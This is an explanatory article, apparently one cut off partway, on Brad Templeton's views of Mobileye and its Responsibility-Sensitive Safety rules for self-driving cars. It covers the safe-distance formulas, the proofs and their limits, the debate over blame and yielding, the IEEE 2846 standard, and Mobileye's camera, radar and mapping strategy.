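# Brad Templeton on Mobileye and its Responsibility-Sensitive Safety model

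## Templeton, Mobileye and how the RSS model works

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) is a set of mathematical rules for self-driving cars. Three researchers at Mobileye, an Israeli maker of driver-assistance systems, published it in 2017. The rules set how much room a car must keep around it and what it must do when it has less. They are meant to ensure that the car never causes an accident through its own driving decisions. Brad Templeton, a writer and consultant on self-driving cars, has written about the company and the model.

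Templeton, who calls self-driving cars "robocars", came to them from the internet business. In *Welcome to Brad Ideas* he writes that he founded the first "dot-com" company in 1989 and spent 20 years at the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil-liberties group, ten of them as chairman. He discloses that he has worked for the industry he covers. In a disclaimer in his article *Google Robocars*, he says he began consulting for Google's self-driving team, now Waymo, in January 2011. He worked there for two years, according to Robohub, a robotics news site. In *Speaking on Robocars* he says he also worked with the delivery-robot company Starship and advised the chief executives of Cruise and Zoox on founding their companies. The Foresight Institute's *Brad Templeton* profile also lists Quanergy, which works on lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light. He does not name Mobileye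 as a client, but Waymo and Zoox work on robotaxis, a business Mobileye is now entering, and a lidar company has a stake in how far cars can rely on cameras, Mobileye's speciality.

Amnon Shashua, a professor at the Hebrew University, founded Mobileye in 1999. Its main business is cameras, chips and software for driver assistance (ADAS), systems that help a human driver who remains responsible for the car. The company had recently passed 100 million chips sold when Cutress interviewed Shashua for *An Exclusive Interview with Mobileye CEO Prof. Amnon Shashua* (2022). Intel offered to buy Mobileye a few months before the RSS paper appeared. Robohub's *Intel to acquire Mobileye for \$15.3 billion* (2017) described the deal as the largest purchase of an Israeli technology firm up to then. Mobileye went public again in 2022, with Intel keeping most of the shares, and announced its own robotaxi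 business in June 2026. Templeton has some first-hand knowledge of the company. His post *Analysis of MobilEye strategy in robocars and video interview* (2022) introduced an interview he had filmed with Shashua.

### The problem RSS addresses

No driving rule can keep a car out of every accident. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, give the example of a car in the middle lane of a highway, surrounded by other cars. If those cars close in, the central car can do nothing to avoid a crash, and the only way to rule out such situations is to leave it parked. Templeton, in *Anatomy of a Robocar Accident*, reports that every developer he has spoken to wants fewer accidents but privately admits that some are inevitable. The Mobileye researchers therefore chose the narrower goal of a car that never causes an accident and that makes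 up for reasonable mistakes by other drivers.

They wanted a proof because a driving record would take too long to build. Human driving in the United States produces roughly one fatal accident per million hours. They assume that society will want machines to do a thousand times better, or one per billion hours. A billion hours at 30 miles per hour is 30 billion miles, and any change to the planner (the software that chooses the car's path and speed) would restart the count. Even a finished test would leave doubt, because a system that has an accident with probability *p* in each hour has at least a 13.5% chance of getting through 1/*p* hours without one. Simulation would not remove the doubt either, since a new planner may do something odd that confuses human drivers in a way the simulator's designers never modelled.

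Their alternative starts from the duty of care in tort law, the obligation to take "reasonable care" when one's actions could harm others. Traffic codes settle speed limits and stop signs. Much of the rest is what Mobileye's *RSS Explained* calls implicit rules, such as how closely to follow another car. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues wanted to turn these into mathematics that would match people's own sense of careful driving without making the car so timid that it blocks traffic. They began with five rules:

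1. Do not hit the car in front.
2. Do not cut in recklessly.
3. Treat right of way as given, not taken.
4. Take care where visibility is limited.
5. Avoid a crash whenever you can do so without causing another.

RSS's terminology has changed since the launch. Engadget's *Intel proposes a mathematical formula for self-driving car safety* (2017) reported a "Safe State" and a "Default Emergency Policy", while the 2018 revision of the RSS paper uses "safe distance" and "proper response".

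### Safe distance behind another car

Take two cars in one lane, travelling the same way. The front car may brake hard at any moment, and the rear car needs time to react. RSS works from the worst case within stated limits: the front car brakes as hard as the limits allow, while the rear car speeds up throughout its reaction time and then brakes only as hard as the rules demand. The safe distance is the gap that this sequence just uses up by the time both cars have stopped:

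$$
d_{\min}=\max\left\{0,\; v_r\rho+\frac{1}{2}a_{\text{max,accel}}\,\rho^2+\frac{(v_r+\rho\, a_{\text{max,accel}})^2}{2a_{\text{min,brake}}}-\frac{v_f^2}{2a_{\text{max,brake}}}\right\}
$$

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| $d_{\min}$ | smallest safe gap, from the rear car's front end to the front car's back end | to be found |
| $v_r$ | speed of the rear car | 30 m/s |
| $v_f$ | speed of the front car | 30 m/s |
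| $\rho$ | reaction time of the rear car | 0.5 s |
| $a_{\text{max,accel}}$ | most the rear car may accelerate during the reaction time | 3 m/s² |
| $a_{\text{min,brake}}$ | least the rear car must brake afterwards | 4 m/s² |
| $a_{\text{max,brake}}$ | most the front car is expected to brake | 8 m/s² |

The first two terms are the distance the rear car travels while reacting. The third is its braking distance from the higher speed it has reached by then. The last is the front car's stopping distance, which reduces the required gap because the front car keeps moving while it brakes. Taking the maximum with zero keeps the result from going negative when the front car is much faster.

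At 30 m/s (108 km/h, or 67 mph), the rear car covers 15 m plus 0.38 m while reacting and another 124.03 m while braking. The front car needs 56.25 m to stop, so the safe distance is about 83 m, or 2.8 seconds of driving. If the rear car must also brake at 8 m/s², its braking distance falls to 62 m and the safe distance to about 21 m, or 0.7 seconds.

Both cases use the same speeds and reaction time, so the 62 m difference comes entirely from one assumption about brakes. Faster reactions matter less. Hasuo (2022), in *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, cites values with the same two braking rates, a reaction time of 0.3 s and acceleration of 2 m/s², which still give about 70 m at 30 m/s.

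An 83 m gap is hard to reconcile with Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues' wish for a car that fits into traffic. Elsewhere in the paper, they dismiss a 45 m gap at the same speed as more than drivers normally leave. The 21 m gap is practical, but it protects the rear car only if that car can brake at 8 m/s² when it has to, on wet roads as well as dry ones. The assumption about the front car's braking involves a similar choice. If that braking has no upper limit, the last term vanishes and the gap grows to 139 m, the distance needed behind a stationary car. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to set the numbers, perhaps with different values for robots and humans and for rain or ice. The proof holds for both cautious and bold values, so it doesn't help regulators choose between them.

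### From a safe gap to a required action

The sideways rule follows the same pattern. Cars wobble slightly within their lanes, so the definition ignores small fluctuations and keeps a margin, μ, for them. In its worst case, both cars accelerate towards each other for the reaction time and then brake sideways until neither is drifting. The sideways distance is safe if at least μ remains between them. All positions are relative to the lane, so a car following a bend does not count as moving sideways.

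Two cars can collide only if they are too close both lengthwise and sideways. Under RSS, a situation becomes dangerous when both distances are unsafe, and whichever distance became unsafe last determines how each car must respond. When one car follows another, the sideways distance is already unsafe, so danger begins when the lengthwise distance also becomes unsafe, and the rear car has to brake. When two cars run side by side, danger begins when one drifts too close to the other, and the drifting car has to stop drifting, which is how RSS deals with reckless cutting in.

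The required action is called the proper response. During the reaction time, a rear car may move in any way within the acceleration limit. It must then brake at the minimum rate or harder until the gap is safe again. The front car must not brake harder than the assumed maximum. If two cars meet head-on in one lane, both must brake, and the one going the wrong way must brake harder.

In a working car, these rules would normally be used to check the planner's decisions. Slides by Jack Weast on the site of NIST, the US standards agency, show a planner built on machine learning proposing an action and a separate checker testing whether it is safe. Hasuo likens this to an established design in control engineering, in which a complicated controller drives until a safety condition is about to fail, and then a simple one takes over. This design is attractive because nobody has to prove anything about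 the complicated controller.

### Junctions, blocked views and other people's mistakes

RSS also includes rules for priority where roads cross. A driver on the main road need not brake for a car approaching from a side road as long as that car can still stop before the junction. But if a car gets stuck halfway across a junction and its light turns red, a second car arriving on green must stop for it if there is enough room. This follows the RSS rule that right of way is given, not taken. The same reasoning applies to a pedestrian who steps onto a crossing against the light. An approaching car must brake if it is still at a safe distance. If the pedestrian steps out closer than that and the car hits them, the car is not responsible under RSS.

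A planner that allowed for a hidden car at any possible speed could never pull out past the corner of a building. RSS therefore lets the planner assume that hidden road users are not moving unreasonably fast, with limits that depend on the place and on who has priority. The car must approach slowly enough to cope with anything inside those limits. For example, the planner may assume that a child behind a parked car will not dash out. How much the car slows down beside a row of parked cars depends on what sideways speed is chosen as reasonable for a pedestrian.

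The fifth rule applies when another car has failed to respond properly. The planner projects that car's current motion forward and searches for a way to brake or move aside that avoids the collision. If one exists that respects the car's obligations to everyone else nearby, the car must take it, even if the other car would be at fault for the crash.

### The guarantee and what it assumes

The proof for a single lane is an induction over time. A car may set off only when the situation is not dangerous, so it starts from a safe moment. If the situation never becomes dangerous after that, there is no collision, because danger always comes before a collision. If it does become dangerous, the gap at the first dangerous instant has only just reached the safe distance, which the formula makes long enough for the proper response to stop the car without contact. The response ends with either a safe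 gap or a stopped car, and a stopped car may not move off until the gap is safe. In both cases the car reaches another safe moment without a collision, and the same argument applies from there.

This is fairly easy to extend to heavy traffic, because each neighbouring car sets an upper limit on the car's acceleration, and obeying the lowest limit satisfies them all. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues note that this could fail if RSS also required drivers to speed up when someone approached fast from behind, since a car could then be required to accelerate and brake at the same time.

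Hasuo points out that the rear car's required braking must be weaker than the front car's maximum, a condition that is easy to miss. The formula compares the cars only at the start and once they have stopped, but if the rear car brakes harder, they can be closest somewhere in between. For example, with no reaction time, a rear car might brake from 30 m/s at 8 m/s² behind a front car braking from 20 m/s at 4 m/s². The formula requires a gap of 6.25 m, but the rear car gains 12.5 m in the first 2.5 seconds, so it would hit the front car. Equal braking rates, as in the 21 m example, are the limiting case in which the formula still works.

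The safety proof also requires other road users to stay within the assumed limits. If the front car brakes harder than the assumed maximum, the rear car may hit it. If everyone follows the rules, no collisions occur, a result the RSS paper calls "utopia". Real traffic falls between these cases. When two road users in plain view of each other collide, RSS holds that at least one of them failed to respond properly and is responsible. When a view is blocked, nobody may be responsible. For example, a car may swerve at the last moment around a stationary vehicle, and the driver behind, who had kept a proper distance from the swerving car, may hit the stationary vehicle. Under RSS, "never causes an accident" therefore means "never breaks these rules", and whether a court or a victim's family would accept that definition is a separate question.

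The largest assumption concerns perception, the software that detects and identifies what is around the car. Templeton's list of ways a robocar can fail, which was not written about RSS, includes not seeing an obstacle, mistaking its own position, skidding, and planning badly with good information. The RSS proof covers only the last of these, so a planner that follows RSS will still not brake for a stopped truck if the perception software fails to report it.

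"On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars" proposes three redundant sensing systems, each built on a different technology, with a majority vote on whether a situation is dangerous. If each system makes a given kind of critical error with probability *p*, the paper shows that the combined probability of a critical error is at most 6*cp*², where *c* measures how far the systems tend to fail together. With *p* at one in 100,000 per hour, this limit is below one in a billion only if *c* is under about 1.7, so the systems would have to fail almost independently. The paper gives reasons to expect this, for instance that rain can interfere with a camera while stray metal can interfere with a radar, but it offers no measured value of *c*.

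The rule set is also unfinished, although Mobileye's *The Unwritten Rules of the Road, Codified in RSS* (2023) calls the model "comprehensive". Hasuo, who is clearly sympathetic to RSS, wrote a year earlier that researchers must work out and prove the rules for one driving scenario at a time, and that a huge number of scenarios remained.

### A computer-checked proof

Hasuo also observed that the existing proofs were done on paper and open to human error, and suggested checking them with KeYmaera X, a program for proving properties of machines that move continuously but whose controllers make discrete decisions. Strauss and Mitsch (2023), in *Slow Down, Move Over*, used it on two cars in a single lane, first travelling the same way and then towards each other. They proved that the cars never collide under any controller that follows the RSS rules. For cars travelling the same way, the proof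 relies on the fact that the point where the rear car would stop under its minimum braking never passes the point where the front car would stop under its maximum braking.

They then proved that no shorter distance is safe. If the cars start even slightly closer than the formula allows, the worst permitted behaviour ends in a crash. The 83 m in the example therefore includes no extra margin, and a shorter gap would require different assumptions.

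Strauss and Mitsch also used their model to derive monitors that check a car's behaviour against the rules as it drives. In one simulation, a faulty controller kept accelerating for one time step after it should have begun to brake. The monitor raised the alarm at that step, when the proper response could still have prevented the collision that followed.

Their proofs do not cover sideways movement, so the rule on cutting in has still not been checked this way. The method used for lengthwise movement does not apply directly, because a car must stop before it reverses but can drift left and then right without a pause. They also left tyre friction out of the model because including it would have made the equations of motion much harder to handle.

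## What Templeton says about RSS, and the case for and against it

Templeton discusses RSS in *How's how robocars might drive in the most chaotic of cities*, which he published at Forbes in 2019 and had reposted on his blog by 6 June. The article is about traffic like that of Boston, Bangkok or India, and only two of its paragraphs describe the model. He writes that programmers instinctively make robocars timid, and that a timid driver can't operate in some of these places.

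Slow traffic is manageable even when chaotic, because a slow car can stop almost at once. By Templeton's figures, a car with a reaction time of a third of a second needs 3 m to stop from 15 km/h, 20 m from 50 km/h and 70 m from 100 km/h. He thinks it is "no longer possible to drive extremely conservatively" at higher speeds. He doesn't explain why, but the reason may be that a car keeping 20 m clear in dense traffic leaves room for other drivers to move in.

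Templeton describes RSS as a core of algorithms that decide where a vehicle has right of way. A higher-level driving system on top of it tries out various paths virtually, some of them aggressive. The RSS module rates each path for safety and legality, and the driving system takes the most aggressive one that fits.

Templeton endorses only one part of this, the rule that right of way is given, not taken, which he calls "reasonable". He reports the formal proof as something Mobileye believes it can give, and more aggressive driving as something the company hopes for. His mention of legality doesn't quite match Mobileye's account. According to Shashua's *Paving the Way Toward Safer Roads for All* (2017), a car under RSS may cross a solid line to avoid a collision or get round a double-parked vehicle.

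### One merge, step by step

Suppose a robocar at 15 m/s (54 km/h) has to move left, between two cars travelling at the same speed. Its planner considers three openings: a 70 m gap that will arrive in a while, and gaps of 40 m and 20 m that are there now. The RSS module checks whether the robocar would be a safe distance from the cars in front of and behind it.

With the cautious braking values from the earlier example, each of those distances is about 28 m. The robocar itself adds 5 m, so the opening must be at least 61 m long and the car has to wait. If the rear car in each pair can brake as hard as the one ahead, the safe distance falls to 11 m and the required opening to 27 m. The 40 m opening is then long enough, and a planner of the kind Templeton describes would take it. The extra aggression that Mobileye hopes for therefore comes from the assumption about brakes, since the proof only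 sets limits for the planner once somebody has chosen the numbers.

The driver behind may speed up to close the opening. If the gap becomes too short before the robocar has drifted close sideways, the robocar must stop drifting. If the robocar is already close alongside, the other driver must brake. A driver who refuses can still keep the robocar out, because RSS requires the robocar to avoid the crash if it can do so without causing another. *Formal Verification of Safety Architectures for Automated Driving* (2023) describes a version of the planner-and-checker design in which the planner then gets control back only once the safety condition holds with some margin.

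### The trouble with always yielding

Templeton's one objection to RSS is that drivers will cut off a robocar if they know it will always give way. This is unpleasant for passengers and slows traffic for everyone. The objection applies to any car that always yields, with or without RSS.

In replies to readers below the post, he gives examples of how others could take advantage of a robocar. A line of cars could pull one after another into the gap in front of it. At a four-way stop, a driver who arrives second could go first. Other robocars could learn to do the same. He writes that "you can't play poker when everybody knows you are bluffing," so robocars can bluff only for now, while few people know how they behave.

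Intel (2019), then Mobileye's owner, described careful driving as a social contract that people uphold because everyone is better off when they do. Templeton argues that some drivers will benefit from others' care without driving carefully themselves, and that a car that always yields gives them no reason to change.

The safe-distance formula makes this worse. Human drivers shut out a queue-jumper by closing up to the car in front. At 15 m/s, the formula requires a gap of 11 m, more than two car lengths, even with the bolder braking values. The required gap becomes too small for another car only at very low speeds, such as 5 m/s, where it is about 4 m.

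Templeton offers several remedies. The most radical, which he says he first suggested five years earlier, is that an empty robocar with a clear right of way should very occasionally refuse to yield, braking enough to make the contact harmless but not enough to prevent it. He never proposes hitting pedestrians. Less radically, he suggests that a fleet operator could keep a record of drivers who cut off its cars and make the cars less likely to yield to them, or give prosecutors video of the worst offenders.

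At odds of one in 100, and with Templeton's figure of \$1,000 to \$2,000 to replace a modern bumper, the expected repair bill for each cut-in would be \$10 to \$20 per damaged bumper. That is a lot to pay to save a few seconds, so the deterrent could plausibly work.

RSS, however, forbids deliberately bumping another car. Shashua writes that a car may not cause a collision even when it has the right of way, and may not trade one accident for another that seems less severe, since there might be a baby in the back seat of the other car. Templeton concedes that a robocar cannot always see children in other cars, and relies on hitting those cars no harder than a bumper car would. One reader, signing as FKA, replied that a deliberate crash is illegal and that the delays would be minor, perhaps five seconds at a four-way stop. Templeton answered that in a city full of aggressive drivers the robocar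 "never gets to go", then admitted that "never" was too strong, and neither of them had measurements. By the end Templeton called the deliberate bump an extreme proposal for an extreme problem and preferred reporting offenders to the police, which is compatible with RSS.

### Avoiding blame and avoiding crashes

Outside critics have worried more about what RSS means by safety. Intel announced RSS as a way to ensure that a car "does not cause accidents for which it can be blamed". The Times of Israel reported in *Mobileye's CEO sets out formula for safe and cheap self-driving cars* that the model's creators also expected it to make liability risks clear for consumers, carmakers and insurers. To some readers, RSS looked like a system for protecting the manufacturer.

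Shashua replied in November 2017 that this was a misunderstanding, and that human judgment includes avoiding accidents as well as blame. The rules partly support him, since a robocar must stop for a car blocking a junction even when the robocar has a green light.

But the test he set his critics was about blame. He wrote that they would need to find an accident in which RSS assigned blame contrary to common sense. Mobileye had looked for one in a US government study of 6 million crashes, using 37 scenarios that covered 99.4% of them, and had found none. It later described the exercise in *Implementing the RSS Model on NHTSA Pre-Crash Scenarios*. Work of this kind can show whether RSS assigns blame correctly, but not how often a car that follows RSS would crash.

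Philip Koopman, a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, has drawn this distinction for years. "Assigning blame does not make roads safer," he wrote in *The AV Blame Game* (2022). In *Blame-Free Robotaxi Crashes Are Still Crashes*, which does not mention RSS, he imagines a robotaxi that brakes unexpectedly or harder than people do, so human drivers keep rear-ending it. It is never at fault, but it has twice as many crashes as a human driver, and its passengers are hurt just as badly.

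RSS would allow that car. A robocar that brakes at 7 m/s² for an obstacle that isn't there stays within the 8 m/s² limit in the earlier example, so the driver who hits it is responsible. Koopman's other complaint, that counting only at-fault crashes gives no credit for defensive driving, applies less to RSS, which requires a car to avoid, where it can, crashes that others would cause.

*Feasible Action Space Reduction for Quantifying Causal Responsibility in Continuous Spatial Interactions* (2025) may also provide the scenario that Shashua asked for. It argues that RSS can assign responsibility in problematic ways when a vehicle departs from the proper response and this helps other road users. Templeton described a similar case in 2019. A car cuts in front of a robocar that has a human driver close behind it. If the robocar brakes fully, the driver behind may hit it hard, so it brakes less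 and gently bumps the car that cut in. Under RSS it should have braked fully, since the driver behind was too close and would have been responsible for any crash. Many people would prefer the gentle bump, and Templeton asks whether the company should be punished for it.

The two sides have since moved closer. Mobileye's later *The Mobileye Safety Methodology for Fully Autonomous Driving* says that a safe system needs both a long average time between failures and a duty of care. Koopman and Widen, writing about how safe is safe enough, want a car to be no riskier overall than human drivers, to avoid negligent driving, and not to shift risk onto vulnerable people. RSS mainly addresses negligence. Koopman also raises the problem that companies now judge their own crashes. RSS could help with this, because an outside reviewer could apply its explicit rules to a car's logs if the company handed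 them over.

### Ice, worn brakes and timid cars

Koopman also examined the model itself in *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (2019), written with Beth Osyk and Intel's Jack Weast. Intel funded the work, so the paper's criticisms are more credible than its praise. Three years before Hasuo, the paper identified the mid-braking collisions that the distance formula misses. It proposed also calculating the gap needed up to the moment when the two speeds match, and using that figure if it is larger than the formula's result.

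The harder problem is that the values a car must use in the formula are uncertain. Brakes fade, tyres wear, and the car in front may be on a cleared strip of road while the one behind is on ice. Koopman and colleagues calculated safe distances for two cars at 25 m/s (90 km/h) over a range of braking abilities. The distance is about 40 m when both cars brake well, but 727 m when the rear car is on ice and the front car has excellent grip. Nobody would accept a 727 m gap on a dry summer road, and Koopman and colleagues warn that values chosen to cover every case would make a car "excessively timid".

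Even a very long gap can fail to prevent a collision. In one of their examples, a car slides down an icy hill into a valley and up the other side, then slides back and hits the car that had been following far behind.

Their answer is to divide driving conditions into many small categories, such as flat dry road or steep icy road, and to prove safety separately for each. The car then classifies its current conditions and uses the distances for that category. Beside a row of parked cars, it might normally treat the risk of a child running out as low, but slow to a crawl if a ball rolls into the street. This would let a car drive assertively on a good road without ignoring ice. However, the guarantee holds only if the car has identified its conditions correctly. That is a matter of probability, so the approach still needs the statistical evidence that the proof was supposed to replace.

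### Light regulation or a common rule

Templeton set out his views on regulation in *Regulating Robocar Safety* in 2015, two years before RSS. He argues that companies must already pay when a design mistake in their machines hurts someone, and that this has made every developer he has met at a large organisation extremely focused on safety. Seat belts, airbags and anti-lock brakes were all on sale for years before any rules required them. In his view, regulators cannot yet say how robocars should achieve safety or how to test it, because the developers don't know either. He thinks rules written too early would preserve old methods and favour large firms, and that any delay would lead to deaths robocars could have prevented. He prefers that companies certify their own cars against broad goals, and such light regulation would also suit the companies he has consulted for.

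In a later post, *An alternative to specific regulations for robocars*, he suggests doubling the damages for crashes that robocars cause, perhaps for a decade, instead of setting specific safety rules. He estimates that human drivers' crashes cost about 6 cents a mile in insurance.

Mobileye wants more than this. In a post with the same title as Shashua's reply, the company said it hoped the industry would adopt RSS as a standard for all autonomous vehicles. It also wrote in *The Mobileye Safety Methodology* that the regulator should decide how often a system may fail.

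Templeton does not compare his position with Mobileye's in these articles, so this comparison is inferred. Like the RSS researchers, he thinks that nobody can require millions of hours of driving before each software release. (The Register's *Mobileye's autonomous cars are heading to California* (2018) objected that nobody had asked for that anyway.) Templeton instead relies heavily on simulators, which can run billions of virtual miles, while Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues doubt that simulation is enough. A law that imposed RSS in 2017 would have been the kind of early standard he warns against. But he also writes that robocar developers could meet, agree on proper behaviour and have the results codified. RSS as a voluntary proposal fits that quite well, and it prescribes how a car should behave but not how to build it.

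Templeton's confidence in liability is open to challenge. Koopman argues that insurance weakens the incentive liability creates, because a company can pay somewhat higher premiums and still make money. By Templeton's figures, if a robocar were only as safe as a human driver, doubled damages would add 60 cents to the cost of a ten-mile trip, which many operators could absorb. In his congressional testimony (2023), Koopman went further, saying that companies have significant incentives to cut corners on safety.

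Another weakness of self-certification is that separate tests by each company would not rule out vehicles being unsafe with each other. Li, Fiaschi and colleagues (2026), in *Compatibility and future-proof testing for multi-agent systems*, prove that machines which are each safe alongside the same reference machines can still be unsafe together. RSS deals with this by giving every vehicle the same rules, but Li and colleagues see a drawback in that, because everyone must commit in advance to one way of settling conflicts. Under RSS, that includes the yielding that Templeton expects drivers to exploit.

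### What became of the standard

The IEEE, an engineering standards body, published a related standard, IEEE 2846, in April 2022. Weast had chaired the group behind it for more than two years. The standard covers common situations such as following another vehicle, driving beside a cyclist or approaching a junction with a blocked view. For each, it lists what a developer must assume about other road users, for instance that the car ahead may brake at up to some maximum rate.

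The standard contains traces of RSS. Slides from IEEE (2022) list features shared by the safety models that contributors submitted, including "proper responses" and a definition of a hazardous situation. But the scope given in IEEE's *WG: VT/ITS/ADS Behavioral Safety* does not name RSS. It excludes perception errors and states that the standard does not guarantee overall safety. Li and colleagues add that the standard does not specify how the robocar should behave or how to test whether it complies. The committee therefore standardised the kind of assumptions that RSS needs but left out the required response, which RSS's proof depends on.

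The values chosen for those assumptions matter a good deal. The IEEE slides cite a German rule that lets a developer assume the vehicle ahead brakes at no more than 10 m/s². Using that figure instead of 8 m/s² would lengthen the 83 m gap in the earlier example to 94 m. A companion document, IEEE 3321, now gives developers guidance on choosing such values.

IEEE's June status report records that Weast stepped down in 2022. Francesca Favaro of Waymo took over as acting chair. By May 2026, according to IEEE (2026), the group had approved an amendment covering more scenarios and road users. Its eight voting members were Aurora, Denso, Foretellix, Qualcomm, Nvidia, Uber, Waymo and Zoox. Neither Mobileye nor Intel was a voting member, but the group also had four non-voting companies, which IEEE does not name.

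Researchers still use RSS widely, often as a measuring tool. *ScenePilot* (2026) loosens the RSS distances, because they are deliberately conservative, and then uses them to generate dangerous test scenarios for self-driving software. *Safe Arrival Scheduling at Constraint Waypoints in UAM Corridors* (2026) uses the RSS formula to space out aircraft, and cautions that its effect on traffic flow "is not guaranteed".

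By a rough calculation, a lane of identical 5 m cars travelling at 30 m/s, all keeping exactly the RSS distance, would carry about 1,200 cars an hour with the cautious braking values and about 4,100 with the bold ones.

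## Templeton's assessment of Mobileye's strategy

Mobileye's plan for self-driving cars combines RSS, two separate perception systems, and a way of making maps from data that customers' cars send in. Shashua presented all three at CES in January 2021, in a talk that Schultz (2021), in *CES 2021*, recorded minute by minute for Intel. A week later Templeton, who had been writing about elements of the plan for eight years, called it "different and interesting" in a short blog post, *MobilEye details their unusual strategy* (2021). He wrote that Mobileye was talked about less than its rivals, although it was the most established in working with carmakers. He also wrote that its approach to mapping and to combining sensors was very different.

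### Cameras as the main sensor

In 2013 the New York Times described a ride in Mobileye's prototype. It was one of several stories suggesting that cameras would make robocars affordable, since the lidar on the most advanced cars cost \$75,000. Templeton replied in *Affordable robocars* (2013) that this price was a poor guide to future prices, because the maker built the units by hand in small numbers. People could have dismissed disk drives on the same grounds in 1982, when a small one cost \$3,000. He cared more about which sensor would be best once robocars were ready to sell.

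Templeton expected lidar to prevail over cameras, for reasons he gives in *Cameras or Lasers?*, a companion essay he has since revised. Lidar measures the distance to any large object in the road, even if the software cannot identify it. A camera produces a flat image, from which software must detect the object and work out its distance. Using two cameras helps only up to about 60 m. Software can also use the way objects shift against their background as the robocar moves, but a stalled car straight ahead, where this help is needed most, hardly shifts. Templeton thought mass production would reliably make lidar cheaper, while cameras needed software breakthroughs that nobody could predict the timing of. He described Mobileye as perhaps the leader in machine vision for driving, but he didn't think faster chips would be enough without those breakthroughs.

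Templeton accepted cameras for cars with a supervising driver, who can catch the mistakes. Removing the driver is much harder. A system that is right 99% of the time makes 10,000 times as many errors as one that is right 99.9999% of the time. Shashua made a similar point in 2021 when he said that driver assistance and self-driving can have the same capabilities and differ only in how long the system runs between failures.

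Mobileye's camera system has 11 cameras and two of its EyeQ chips. The software builds a three-dimensional model from the images and searches it with the kind of algorithms that other developers use on lidar data. It also runs different algorithms on the same images in parallel, so that one can detect what another misses. Mobileye sells this system as SuperVision, which steers the car while the driver keeps watching the road. Mobileye adds radar and lidar for driverless cars.

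Mobileye therefore relies on cameras alone only where Templeton thought they were good enough. Tesla wants to do without lidar altogether, which Templeton called "a silly hope" in a 2015 reply to a reader. He agreed that cameras would eventually be enough on their own, but expected lidar to become cheap first, within a couple of years. In 2016 he told readers that Quanergy, which he advised, would have a \$250 lidar that year. But in 2021 Shashua was still looking for drastic cuts in the cost of lidar before he could put it in ordinary cars. Templeton's forecast that the first consumer robocars would arrive between 2017 and 2019 was also too optimistic.

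### The break with Tesla

Mobileye's chips were central to Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, until the two companies fell out. In *Mobileye Is Ending Its Relationship With Tesla on Future Self-Driving Car Tech*, Korosec (2016) reported the break on 26 July 2016, seven months after Elon Musk insisted that Tesla would stay with Mobileye.

Templeton gave both companies' accounts of their dispute that September in *Tesla Radar, MobilEye fight and the Comma One \$1,000 add-on-box* (2016). Mobileye hinted that it had worried about Tesla using its product unsafely, while people were already arguing over a fatal Autopilot crash. Tesla said Mobileye had learned of Tesla's in-house vision project and refused to supply more chips unless Tesla dropped it. Templeton called the dispute "a nasty spat" and did not take sides.

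Templeton was more interested in what Tesla's project meant for Mobileye's business. Mobileye designs chips for particular kinds of computation, which makes them cheaper, faster and less power-hungry than general-purpose processors. But such a chip takes years to bring to production, so its designers have to guess which computations will matter by then. Templeton thought Mobileye had guessed "pretty well", but that neural networks were giving competitors a chance to guess better or to succeed with more flexible chips. Training data didn't protect Mobileye from Tesla, because both companies were collecting plenty of it.

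Tesla and Mobileye also disagreed about how self-driving cars would reach the public. According to Inverse, a news site, Tesla planned to keep improving the software in cars it had already sold until they could drive themselves. Mobileye wanted to finish developing a product for several carmakers before releasing it.

### Two complete views of the road

Most developers merge the data from all their sensors into a single model of the surroundings. Mobileye's *True Redundancy* objects that sensors used this way often complement each other without being able to replace each other. Mobileye instead builds two full models, one from cameras and the other from radar and lidar. Shashua said in 2021 that each system could drive the car alone. That is a demanding standard for the radar and lidar system because, as Templeton points out, lidar cannot see the colour of a traffic light. Shashua admitted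 that leaving out cameras "makes life a bit more difficult".

The RSS paper argued in 2017 that separate systems are easier to validate, because neither needs the billions of hours of test driving that a single system would. If two systems fail independently, the chance that both fail in the same hour is the product of their separate chances, so two systems that each fail once in about 32,000 hours would fail together once in a billion hours. Measuring a failure rate of one in 32,000 hours takes only a few hundred thousand hours of driving.

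But suppose one failure in a hundred has a cause that affects both systems, such as heavy snow or an error in a shared map. They would then fail together about once in 3 million hours, more than 300 times as often as if their failures were independent. Testing each system separately could not reveal this. The company would have to run both systems side by side for millions of hours to see one joint failure at that rate, and for billions of hours to show that joint failures are as rare as the argument needs. Driving data alone therefore can't confirm that the systems are independent without the joint testing that independence was supposed to make unnecessary.

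The car also has to do something when its systems disagree, a dilemma Templeton describes in *Cameras or Lasers?*. A car that brakes whenever any sensor reports an obstacle will miss fewer real ones, but it will also brake for every sensor's false alarms. Driving Vision News' *Mobileye CEO Presentation "Now. Next. Beyond"* (2025), a summary of Shashua's talk at CES 2025, reports that with three sensors, braking whenever any one of them signals for it would triple the rate of unnecessary braking. A majority vote would reduce the false alarms, but it suits yes-or-no questions better than questions such as how far to steer. Mobileye designed its solution, Primary-Guardian-Fallback, so that a failure would require at least two subsystems to go wrong.

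Templeton's essay contains a more basic objection to keeping the systems apart, although he does not apply it to Mobileye. He writes that good sensor fusion uses the raw data from all the sensors, without first determining whether each has detected something. A pedestrian at dusk might leave a faint trace in both the camera image and the radar signal. A merged system could combine the traces and detect the person, while two separate systems might each discard theirs. Mobileye gives up some of this sensitivity in the hope that the systems' errors will be independent.

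Templeton and Mobileye agree most closely on radar. In his 2016 post, Templeton explained that car radars of the time could not judge height, so they could not distinguish a stalled car from a sign above the lane. A map of known signs and bridges would solve most of this problem, but the radar still could not tell a stalled car under a bridge from the bridge itself. He suggested building radars with much finer resolution. In 2021 Shashua announced one with 2,304 virtual channels, 12 times as many as existing models, and hoped that the car could eventually drive using radar without lidar. By 2025 Mobileye was using a stationary vehicle under a bridge as an example of what its new radar could detect.

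### Maps from customers' cars

In 2021, Shashua thought that software could detect other road users almost as well as people do, but could not yet work out everything about the road, such as who has priority or which light applies to which lane. Mobileye's cars are meant to get that information from a map.

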